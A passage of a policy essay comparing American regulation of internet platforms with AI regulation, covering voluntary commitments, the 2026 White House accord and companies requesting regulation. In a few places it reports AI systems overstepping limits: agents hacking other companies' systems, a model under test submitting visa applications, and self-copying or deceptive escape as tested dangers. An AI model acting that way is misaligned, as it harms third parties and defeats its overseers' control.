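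The premise about delay is weaker, because it depends on the rule. America's largest companies had spent an average of about $16 million each on complying with the GDPR by May 2018, according to figures Bradford cites, which is a small expense for companies of that size. Requiring a frontier developer to publish its safety procedures would probably delay it very little, but a federal licence that took a year to obtain would delay it much more. People who invoke China rarely say which kind of rule they mean.

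Some rules might even help the United States compete with China. The Plan says the country must prevent malicious actors from stealing its advanced technologies, and a legal duty on developers to secure their models would serve that aim. The US government already restricts American companies to compete with China when it limits their sales of advanced chips.

Chinese companies are not necessarily free of regulation either. Bradford wrote in 2024 that China had left its technology companies largely unburdened "until very recently". Their growth in that period supports the case for light regulation, and Jack Ma, co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, credited that growth to the early lack of rules. But the more Beijing now restricts its own developers, the less domestic rules put American developers at a disadvantage.

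### Did light law make Silicon Valley?

The case for repeating the platform era's approach also assumes that light regulation produced America's technology giants. By one estimate Bradford cites, American companies accounted for 73 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and European companies for less than 4 percent. The dispute is over how much of the gap between them the law explains.

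*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) gives the fullest argument that the law was decisive. Anupam Chander, then a law professor at the University of California, Davis, whose work had support from Google research awards, accepts that universities and venture capital help explain why California did better than other parts of the United States. But he thinks they don't explain why so few other countries produced similar companies. He argues that the difference was that American legislators and judges reduced the legal risks of online business in three areas: liability for what users post, copyright and privacy.

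He asks the reader to imagine a venture capital firm in about 2005, considering a start-up that has millions of users but is losing money. If a court could hold the start-up responsible for everything its users copied or posted, damages might wipe out a $100 million investment. American law removed much of that risk, so investors could fund the start-up's growth. The risk remained elsewhere. In 2009, for instance, South Korea's Supreme Court held four web portals liable for defamation and said they had to delete slanderous posts even if the victim hadn't asked.

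One of Chander's examples is Facebook's News Feed. In 2006, Facebook began showing users' activity to all their friends automatically, without asking the users first. Many protested, but the American government did nothing. European law already required "unambiguous" consent for processing personal data, and Chander doubts that a European company could have launched the same feature.

Chander's Netflix example is better evidence, because it compares one product across many countries. Netflix connected its service to Facebook in 44 of the 45 countries where it operated. The exception was the United States, where a 1988 law protected video rental records and set minimum damages of $2,500 per violation. Netflix had some twenty million American subscribers, so one violation for each would have cost $50 billion, more than the company was worth. The example shows that a single narrow privacy law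 can block a product. It doesn't show that the law held back the company, since Chander himself describes Netflix as the world's most popular internet film service.

Bradford replies that the timing is wrong, because Europe did not regulate the digital economy heavily before 2010, when the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation into Google. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and Europe produced no equivalent of either while its rules were still fairly permissive. In her view, Europe's main law on platform liability, adopted in 2000, closely resembled Section 230. She adds that the EU's later rules mostly affected American companies, which kept innovating.

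She offers four other explanations for the gap:

- European companies face a market split by language, culture and national law. In a 2019 survey, over 60 percent of European businesses called VAT procedures a significant obstacle to trading across the EU.
- Europe's capital markets are shallower, so growing companies find it harder to raise money.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws make founders less willing to take risks.
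- The EU has done less than the United States to attract skilled immigrants.

Bradford acknowledges that the relative weight of these causes is hard to measure. Chander's account of the law before 2010 is more convincing than hers, which seems to overstate how much the 2000 law protected platforms. Chander had examined that law a decade earlier and found its protections much weaker than Section 230's. The law let countries impose duties of care on platforms, made court orders against them easier to get, and did not cover search engines. A host that knew about unlawful material could lose its protection, whereas American courts read Section 230 as protecting a host even then. Europe's 1995 privacy law was milder than the GDPR, but that doesn't show it was as mild as American law.

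Bradford's other four causes would still have held European companies back, whatever the rules on liability and privacy. Chander also has to explain why European and Asian social networks existed under laws he considers so hostile. He suggests that the American giants protected them, since a regulator who challenged a local network would also be threatening Facebook, and that the law kept them from raising money and trying new features. This is plausible but hard to test with so few countries and so many differences between them. The law probably helped American platforms, but nobody has measured by how much.

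Defenders of restraint who rely on Chander can't consistently dismiss the critics' alternative history while treating their own as established. Chander asks whether Facebook could have launched News Feed from Europe, which is the kind of "what if" that ITIF says nobody can answer.

Chander calls American policy a "cobbled industrial policy", in which Congress and the courts deliberately changed the law to favour internet companies. He thinks the public lost privacy and suffered damaged reputations as a result. One of his examples is an actress who could not sue a dating site over a fake profile containing her address, because of Section 230. He leaves open whether the legal privileges should have been temporary help for a young industry, and warns that excessive zeal for internet companies could create "the conditions for a dystopia".

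His account also fits AI only partly. It explains how legal protection helped young companies survive long enough to find a business model. That applies reasonably well to a start-up building a medical or legal service on another company's AI model, but much less to a frontier developer as valuable as OpenAI already was in 2023.

Vance's claim about Europe also has a timing problem. The EU had still not finished its AI Act when Bradford was drafting her article in March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the Act can't explain why the first widely used chatbot came from San Francisco. The older GDPR may have contributed, since it limits how AI developers collect the large amounts of data they need. Bradford cites a survey of small AI companies which found that the GDPR could raise the cost of getting that data. In 2024 she thought it was too early to judge the effects of AI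 regulation itself.

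## The case that AI policy is a different kind of policy

Critics and defenders of light regulation disagree about whether Washington should leave AI developers alone, but most assume that it does. Others dispute that assumption with two separate arguments. The first is that officials worried about AI unusually early, and about catastrophes rather than ordinary consumer harms. The second is that the government now directs AI companies case by case, without published rules. Neither argument depends on the other, because a government can worry about catastrophe without acting, or direct companies for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

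### The argument from catastrophic risk

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Blumenthal's hearing, a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The founders of Facebook or YouTube probably would not have signed anything similar in 2006.

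The concern reached official documents within months. Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report safety test results for their largest models. Its definition of a dangerous model covered models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. Two days later Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit came eleven months after ChatGPT's release, whereas no government held a summit on the dangers of Facebook in its first year.

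Even then, American officials meant different things by catastrophe. In a London speech that week, Vice President Kamala Harris, who represented the United States at Bletchley, said that a faulty algorithm was an existential threat to an older man who lost his health coverage because of it.

The federal government changed how it talked about AI in 2025. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its testing institute. The government continued to address weapons and cyberattacks, but as national security risks.

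The administration's approach changed again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by early May the administration was about to adopt many of the Biden policies it had opposed. In June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, called the emerging capabilities of frontier AI "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

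Official concern in 2026 was more urgent than in 2023, but narrower. The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of frontier models into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as mass unemployment. Trump's June order covers only one kind of misuse, cyberattacks. Fear of a powerful technology can also lead a government to buy from the companies that build it instead of restraining them. Ratcliffe was explaining why the CIA needed to acquire AI faster.

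### The argument from discretion

Five months before the June restrictions, Nelson's essay on the "mirage" of deregulation described the administration's approach as a form of hyper-regulation that puts executive discretion ahead of public accountability. Maroussia Lévesque and Sacha Alanoca had already called the deregulation story a misconception and argued that both Biden and Trump heavily shaped AI (Berkman Klein Center, *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, 2025). They accepted that Washington takes a hands-off approach to applications such as chatbots, but argued that it intervenes heavily in the building blocks of AI.

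Deference leaves a decision to the company, while discretion leaves it to officials who have no published standard that companies could use to predict the outcome. Ordinary regulation differs from both because regulators set the standard before a case arises.

Facebook decided for itself when to launch News Feed, but OpenAI delayed the broad launch of a finished model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In June 2026 the company planned an open launch but agreed to start with a small group of partners instead, although officials had published no test for the model to pass. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

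In July, sources told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. The White House rejected this description. An official said that testing was voluntary and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). That is correct as a description of the June order. But earlier in June, Anthropic had refused a request from senior officials to withdraw two models, and the government then imposed export controls that forced it to do so. After that, any developer would probably hesitate to refuse a government request.

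People who otherwise disagree about regulation support the discretion argument. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also calls it a de facto licensing regime and complains that nobody knows the requirements. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, said that the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the matter, but his criticism is still striking given his recent work for the administration.

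Some of the companies seem to have reached the same view. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier developers told Politico in June 2026 that the ad hoc approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The industry had donated heavily to elect Trump on the promise that he would leave AI alone. The executives spoke during the dispute and had good reason to exaggerate, so their remarks are weak evidence of how much damage the restrictions did, but better evidence that the companies did not feel the government was deferring to them.

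But officials with discretion are not always strict. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the June order lets developers and officials choose "trusted partners" for early access to a model, but does not define the term or limit how long the access lasts. Agencies are to design the system with AI developers, and the order mentions no other group. The essay argues that large companies confident of their access to the White House could gain more from shaping this kind of discretion than from a comprehensive law. On that account, officials could restrict a large company and later protect it from smaller rivals.

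### Comparing the technologies

Appel found social media and generative AI broadly similar for regulators, but also cites the writer Jacob Stern's opposing concern that AI's destructive potential may be far greater. Both can be right, because how similar the two technologies are depends on which feature a policy addresses.

A social network hosts and ranks posts that its users write, but a chatbot's words come from the developer's own model, so the developer can't as easily blame somebody else for them. Appel adds that AI developers tend to moderate content before a user sees it, whereas platforms tend to do so afterwards. This gives the government something to inspect before release. Officials can test a model for its ability to write an attack on a computer network, whereas they could not have tested Facebook in advance for the harm its users would later do to one another. Users may still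 find ways around a model's safeguards after it has been tested.

Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies. The Center for American Progress names three American companies with a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government can deal with three companies directly and informally, which helps explain why discretion is possible at all. But a few companies dominated search and social networking too, so concentration alone doesn't set AI apart. The concentration may not last either. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that CNBC said had largely caught up with the American leaders. K3 is an open-weight model, so the White House can't control who downloads it.

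In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also tells them to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools, as Lau and colleagues report. The government is therefore a major customer of the companies it might regulate, whereas Facebook had no comparable place in the armed forces. This gives the government leverage over AI companies but also a reason not to slow them down.

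One argument for treating AI differently from platforms is that some of its harms can be sudden. An early version of Mythos identified more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month. The federal cybersecurity agency then gave civilian agencies 72 hours to fix the most dangerous kind of flaw, citing AI tools that shorten the time between discovery and attack. The government could wait several years for research on how social media affects teenagers, but it can't do that when it has three days to respond. Yet many of AI's harms look much more like those of platforms. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over content on eating disorders and self-harm that ChatGPT allegedly made available to minors.

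The models that can attack computer systems are often the same ones behind the chatbots that most people use, so comparing AI policy to only one other kind of policy is misleading.

### Is early attention still deference?

The main objection to this argument is that a government can pay attention to AI's dangers, even hold summits on extinction, while requiring nothing of the industry. Officials who believe a technology could kill millions and still leave its safety to the developers are arguably more deferential than officials who have noticed no danger.

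*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) made a version of this objection when Sacks derailed the draft of the June order. It concluded that voluntary measures were the most the administration would accept in frontier AI policy, since even a voluntary scheme had been too much for the president. *A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) also describes the federal approach as piecemeal and voluntary.

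The Super Intelligence Force partly supports this reading. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. One of its leaders, Scott Kupor, argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately, almost exactly what the Clinton White House said about the internet in 1997. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the administration is relying heavily on companies to police themselves. Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to company boards can rival government oversight because they carry serious consequences under securities law.

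The objection defeats the argument from catastrophic risk taken on its own. Biden's reporting requirement was binding, but it lasted only fifteen months, and the Center for American Progress considers it small compared with what Trump's officials have since put together. Nothing else that resulted from the 2023 alarm bound American developers under federal law.

A better reply to the argument from discretion is that a company no longer controls its own conduct if officials effectively decide when it may release its product, even if participation is formally voluntary under the order. The practice continued after the June restrictions ended. By October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi's sources.

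The reply applies only to a handful of models and mostly to one danger. Federal officials have shown no similar interest in deciding when a company may release a chatbot that could harm children. It is also hard to tell whether the reviews are a serious obstacle or a formality. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

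Deference may also have led the government to rely on discretion instead of rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a threat arrived, and would probably overreach. Seventeen days later the government cut off access to Anthropic's models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) likewise attributes the use of "blunt tools" to the lack of a standard process for evaluating models. If that is right, the June episode is poor evidence that Washington had stopped deferring to AI developers as a matter of settled policy. It had written no rules for frontier models, so when it became alarmed it had few options between a request and a shutdown.

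### Expected signs

The two arguments make different predictions. If catastrophic risk drives policy:

- Officials will intervene when a new model shows a dangerous ability, without waiting for complaints from users to build up.
- Intervention will continue under presidents of both parties, because the danger doesn't depend on who is in office.
- Ordinary consumer harms will get much less federal attention than cyberattacks or weapons.

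If discretion is the better description:

- Companies with similar models will get different treatment.
- Restrictions will end through private negotiation, and officials will publish few reasons.
- Developers that once opposed regulation will ask Congress for written rules.

Both arguments would be weaker if the reviews lapsed as soon as companies objected, or if every model passed on the date its developer had chosen, because the government would still be deferring to companies. A law that set published standards for releasing models would also weaken the discretion argument, because it would replace discretion with ordinary regulation.

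The June events offer mixed evidence for the prediction of unequal treatment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), written three days after the government restricted Anthropic, said the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction. Within two weeks, though, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The concern therefore wasn't confined to one disfavoured company, even though Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request.

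## Voluntary commitments and industry self-regulation

Orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 are rare in American technology policy. Officials have much more often asked companies for promises, hoping these would make a law unnecessary. Whether a promise can replace a law depends mostly on who checks that the company keeps it and what happens if it doesn't.

### The advertising codes

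The online advertising industry wrote its first privacy code under the threat of legislation. In 1999 the FTC and the Commerce Department began examining how advertising networks tracked people across websites, and the largest networks formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) to regulate themselves. Members promised to tell people about the tracking and to let them opt out of targeted ads. The FTC praised the code in a July 2000 report to Congress, but a majority of commissioners still asked for legislation, partly because a code can't bind companies that don't join.

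A new FTC chairman dropped that request in 2001. NAI membership fell from about a dozen companies to two within a few years, according to a 2007 report by the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group. The dot-com crash was putting advertising networks out of business at the same time, so the fading threat of a law may explain only part of the decline.

An outside company, TRUSTe, handled complaints against NAI members in the early years, and the NAI's own staff later reviewed members annually. In 2009 a wider group of trade associations published a second code, which became the programme of the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA). Two private organisations policed it, the Council of Better Business Bureaus and a marketing trade association. A company that broke either code risked bad publicity, expulsion or referral to the FTC.

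The codes did change some behaviour. In 2011 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked NAI members' privacy policies and the ads on 100 popular websites. Most members met some of the requirements, but the researchers found many violations, mainly ads without the required label and link.

The bigger problem was that the codes allowed companies to keep tracking users who had opted out. In 2011 the technologist Jonathan Mayer tested 64 NAI members and found that about half left tracking cookies in place after a user opted out. Most of those companies had not broken any promise, because the code offered an opt-out only from targeted ads, not from tracking.

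### Do Not Track

Privacy researchers proposed Do Not Track as a replacement for dozens of separate opt-outs. A user would change one browser setting, and the browser would send every website it visited a request not to track that user. The request worked only if websites and advertising companies chose to honor it, because it did not block tracking itself.

FTC staff backed a Do Not Track setting in December 2010, and browser makers soon added one. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) promised at the White House that its members would honour the signal. The White House said the companies involved delivered nearly 90 percent of targeted online ads. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had already brought companies and privacy advocates together to decide what honouring the signal meant.

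Advertisers and privacy advocates never agreed on how companies should respond to the Do Not Track signal. Advertisers were willing to stop targeting ads but wanted to keep collecting some data, while advocates wanted most of the collection to stop. Then Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) had promised to respect only a choice that users made themselves, and in October 2012 it said it would not penalise members who ignored Microsoft's default. The DAA left the talks in September 2013. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and the World Wide Web Consortium closed the working group in January 2019.

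Nobody enforced Do Not Track because there was no agreed standard. A company that ignored the signal faced no consequence unless it had publicly said it would obey, so companies had a good reason not to commit. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by stating that it ignored it.

The later Global Privacy Control suggests that the technology was not the obstacle. It works in much the same way, but California requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's allegations, including that it had ignored the signal.

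### MySpace and the attorneys general

The state attorneys general who negotiated with MySpace in 2008 could sue it, which gave them more leverage than the White House had over advertisers. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Roy Cooper of North Carolina led the talks. That January MySpace signed a joint statement on child safety with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia. Texas refused to join because the agreement did not require age verification.

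MySpace agreed to make the profiles of 16- and 17-year-olds private by default, to let parents block their children's email addresses from the site, and to answer complaints within set times. For two years, an examiner paid by MySpace and approved by the attorneys general would report to them on how the company handled complaints. The statement set no penalty for a breach, but the attorneys general could still sue under state consumer protection law. They also continued to use their legal powers, and in 2009 MySpace disclosed, in response to a subpoena from Blumenthal, that it had found and removed about 90,000 registered sex offenders.

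The agreement also created a task force to study age verification. The task force reported at the end of 2008 that no single technology would make children safe online, and that bullying by other children was a more common danger than adult predators. Blumenthal rejected that conclusion, so the promise to study the problem produced evidence but no agreement on what to do.

Of the three platform-era arrangements, this one came closest to working like a law, at least for complaints. However, it covered only MySpace, which lost its US lead to Facebook within about a year. Facebook had signed a similar agreement in May 2008, but the attorneys general had to negotiate it separately, as they would have with every new network.

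### The 2023 White House commitments

The Biden White House announced its first AI safety promises on 21 July 2023. The seven original companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises:

1. Test models before release, using both staff and outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
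3. Invest in security to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who steals them to run it.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to tell users that audio or images came from AI.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
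8. Build AI that helps with major problems such as disease and climate change.

Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

The White House set no penalties for breaking the voluntary commitments and appointed nobody to check compliance. Several commitments were also hard to break. A company that spends anything on security has arguably "invested" in it, and almost any research group can prioritise something. Even the more concrete commitments left room for argument. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety report about three weeks later. Because Google had called the first release experimental, it was debatable whether the delay was a breach, and nobody had the job of deciding.

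The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The reporting rule in Biden's October 2023 order made part of the information-sharing promise mandatory. After Trump revoked the order, only the promises remained, and their status was unclear. In March 2025 Anthropic removed a page about the commitments from its website, then said it still stood by them.

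### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tried to measure compliance. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to all sixteen companies' public disclosures about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half.

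The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. This promise matters most if the concern is that a rival state or criminal group will steal a dangerous model.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of security, not that the company has none. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret, so a method that depends on disclosure probably understates their performance on this promise more than on the others. But a company can describe its general approach, or let an outsider confirm that protections exist, without helping a thief. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

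Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, and the tests then went ahead without adequate security checks, Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A score based on public documents would probably not reflect a rushed test unless someone leaked the information.

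The study also does not establish that the promises caused the conduct it found. Anthropic and OpenAI were already testing models with outside experts before July 2023, and would probably have continued anyway. A better way to measure the White House's influence would be to compare each company before and after it signed, or to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. The second comparison is barely possible because there are so few frontier developers.

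### The September 2026 accord

Trump's officials criticised Biden's approach but also relied on companies' promises. The June 2026 testing framework is voluntary, and its review period shrank from 90 days to 30 between drafts, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. All of these companies except xAI had made the 2023 promises. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first seven companies to make those promises, did not sign the accord.

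The accord followed reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to ensure that they don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that problems get fixed.

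The four layers cover fewer subjects than the 2023 promises, omitting watermarks, bias and privacy, but they are much more specific about who inside a company is responsible for safety. They also add a regular outside check on the company's controls, whereas the 2023 promises provided for outside testing of models.

The accord had no dates. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up days after the accord, agreed on some dates with the companies on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Semafor reported the dates first, and the White House published them that evening.

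| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house group to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

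These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 promises, since it is clear whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also had only four weeks to find auditors.

In *Schellman CEO*, a November 2026 article, Avani Desai asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and would presumably gain from strict accreditation, but the question is fair. In 2002 Congress addressed it for financial auditors by creating a board to inspect the firms that check public companies' accounts. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the board of the company that hired it, whereas MySpace's examiner needed the approval of the attorneys general and reported to them.

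In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the broader complaint that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, the minimum standards due in January are internal, so two companies could both meet the deadline with very different standards.

Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) is more favourable. It calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open. The best argument for the accord is that, with Congress at an impasse and Trump opposed to a law, the realistic alternative that autumn was probably nothing.

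### How a promise can bind

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The main legal route to enforcement is the law on deception. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company acts deceptively if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A promise to the White House creates no duty to it, but a company can break this law by making a false public statement about keeping that promise. The FTC could occasionally use the same law against companies that falsely claimed to follow the advertising codes. When Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over a false assurance to users of Apple's Safari browser, the FTC's complaint also cited Google's claim to follow the NAI code.

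Missing a deadline would not be deception in itself. The FTC would have a much better case against a company that falsely told customers an outside auditor had approved its controls. The promise to "aim" for a board meeting is almost impossible to break. Deception law works best against companies that make detailed safety claims and doesn't apply to those that make none, so it gives companies an incentive to keep their promises vague or say nothing.

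When asked on 29 September which agencies would deal with AI misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting, so he should know better than most regulators what the companies agreed to. But he also has a conflict of interest, because he would have to enforce promises whose timetable he helped to negotiate. State attorneys general have similar deception laws and do not have this conflict.

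### Preparing for law or delaying it

A voluntary commitment helps prepare for a law if it gives legislators something to build on, such as a procedure that companies have already tried. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are their plans for managing severe risks. Several had done so by the time California's SB 53 made publication compulsory for the largest developers in 2025. Legislators had working examples, and companies could hardly argue that the task was impossible.

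Do Not Track looks more like a case of delay. Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced a bill in 2011 to require companies to honor the signal. The industry made its White House promise the next year. Rockefeller reintroduced his bill in 2013, complaining that companies had not kept their word, but Congress never passed it. Congress passed so little privacy legislation that the bill might have failed anyway, but the talks gave anyone reluctant to vote for it a respectable reason to wait. They also ended without a definition of tracking that a later bill could have used.

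The wording of a voluntary commitment doesn't reliably show whether it will lead to regulation or substitute for it. Under the 2023 text, regulation was supposed to replace the companies' eight promises, but no federal regulation has replaced most of them. The 2026 accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start", but House Speaker Mike Johnson said at the same event that an earlier House report on AI legislation was obsolete. The timing also fits an attempt to delay regulation. The companies signed five weeks before the midterm elections, when 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

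Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) provides a more useful test. It responds to AI executives who had asked governments to set standards jointly with them, and it recommends accepting, provided that government and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. The accord meets little of this. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and officials have joined them at least once, but the results are not binding.

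None of the accord's four layers requires a company to report incidents to the government, but officials have already asked for this. Gold (2026) writes in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that a State Department spokesman said in October that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and that this led to the task force's first action. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has no statutory authority, so it has no fine or other penalty of its own to enforce this demand.

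The task force could still use the accord to prepare for a law. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to advise on how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", where the auditors' findings would be most useful. But the 120 days end in mid-February, two weeks after the accord's last deadline, so the task force may have to give its advice before any auditor has finished.

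## When companies ask to be regulated

Some of the companies that signed the September 2026 accord had already asked Washington for binding rules, which is some evidence against the view that the industry simply wants officials to leave it alone. But a company risks little by asking for regulation in general terms, so its position on a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants. Facebook's record after 2019 shows how far the two can differ.

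### Facebook's request in 2019

Mark Zuckerberg's *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* (2019) called for new government rules in four areas. On harmful content, he suggested that outside bodies set standards and measure companies against them, and that every major service publish quarterly reports on how well it removed such material. He wanted common standards for verifying political advertisers, and he wanted users to have the right to move their data between services. He also wanted privacy laws modelled on Europe's GDPR, with penalties for companies that broke them.

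Facebook had by then been open to the public for more than twelve years and had more than two billion users. Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, called the appeal "a huge shift" and linked it to the GDPR and to the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. The request therefore came after the harm was public and Europe had legislated.

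Much of the plan would have required little change at Facebook. The company already published removal reports, kept a searchable archive of political ads and had to obey the GDPR in Europe. Zuckerberg also asked for one common privacy framework instead of rules that varied by country and state, nine months after California had passed its own privacy law. He did not name any American bill. By 2021 Facebook was running ads calling for updated internet regulations, pointing out that Congress had last passed comprehensive ones in 1996.

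The company did support some specific measures. In 2018 it endorsed the Honest Ads Act, which would have required large platforms to keep public records of political ads, and Facebook was about to start keeping similar records anyway. In 2021 Zuckerberg told a House hearing that to keep their Section 230 protection, large platforms should have to show they had systems for removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems. Later, as Meta, it backed bills that would make app stores check users' ages, a job that would fall mainly to Apple and Google.

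Meta was less welcoming of regulation when it would bear the costs. An advocacy group it funded campaigned against the antitrust bills of 2021 and 2022, and Zuckerberg was still opposing the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act in 2026. None of these bills was exactly what he had asked for in 2019, so opposing them wasn't simply hypocritical. But it is hard to find an American bill the company supported that would have forced it to change its business much.

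### Altman's request in 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for regulation when his industry was much younger. ChatGPT was six months old when he testified at Blumenthal's hearing in May 2023. He proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", as Cheddar reported. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself onto computers outside the company's control. According to GeekWire, he said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

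Altman's request for a licensing agency went further than Zuckerberg's proposals. Such an agency can keep a product off the market, whereas Zuckerberg mostly proposed standards that Facebook could meet while it kept operating. Altman also asked before any major scandal had forced him to.

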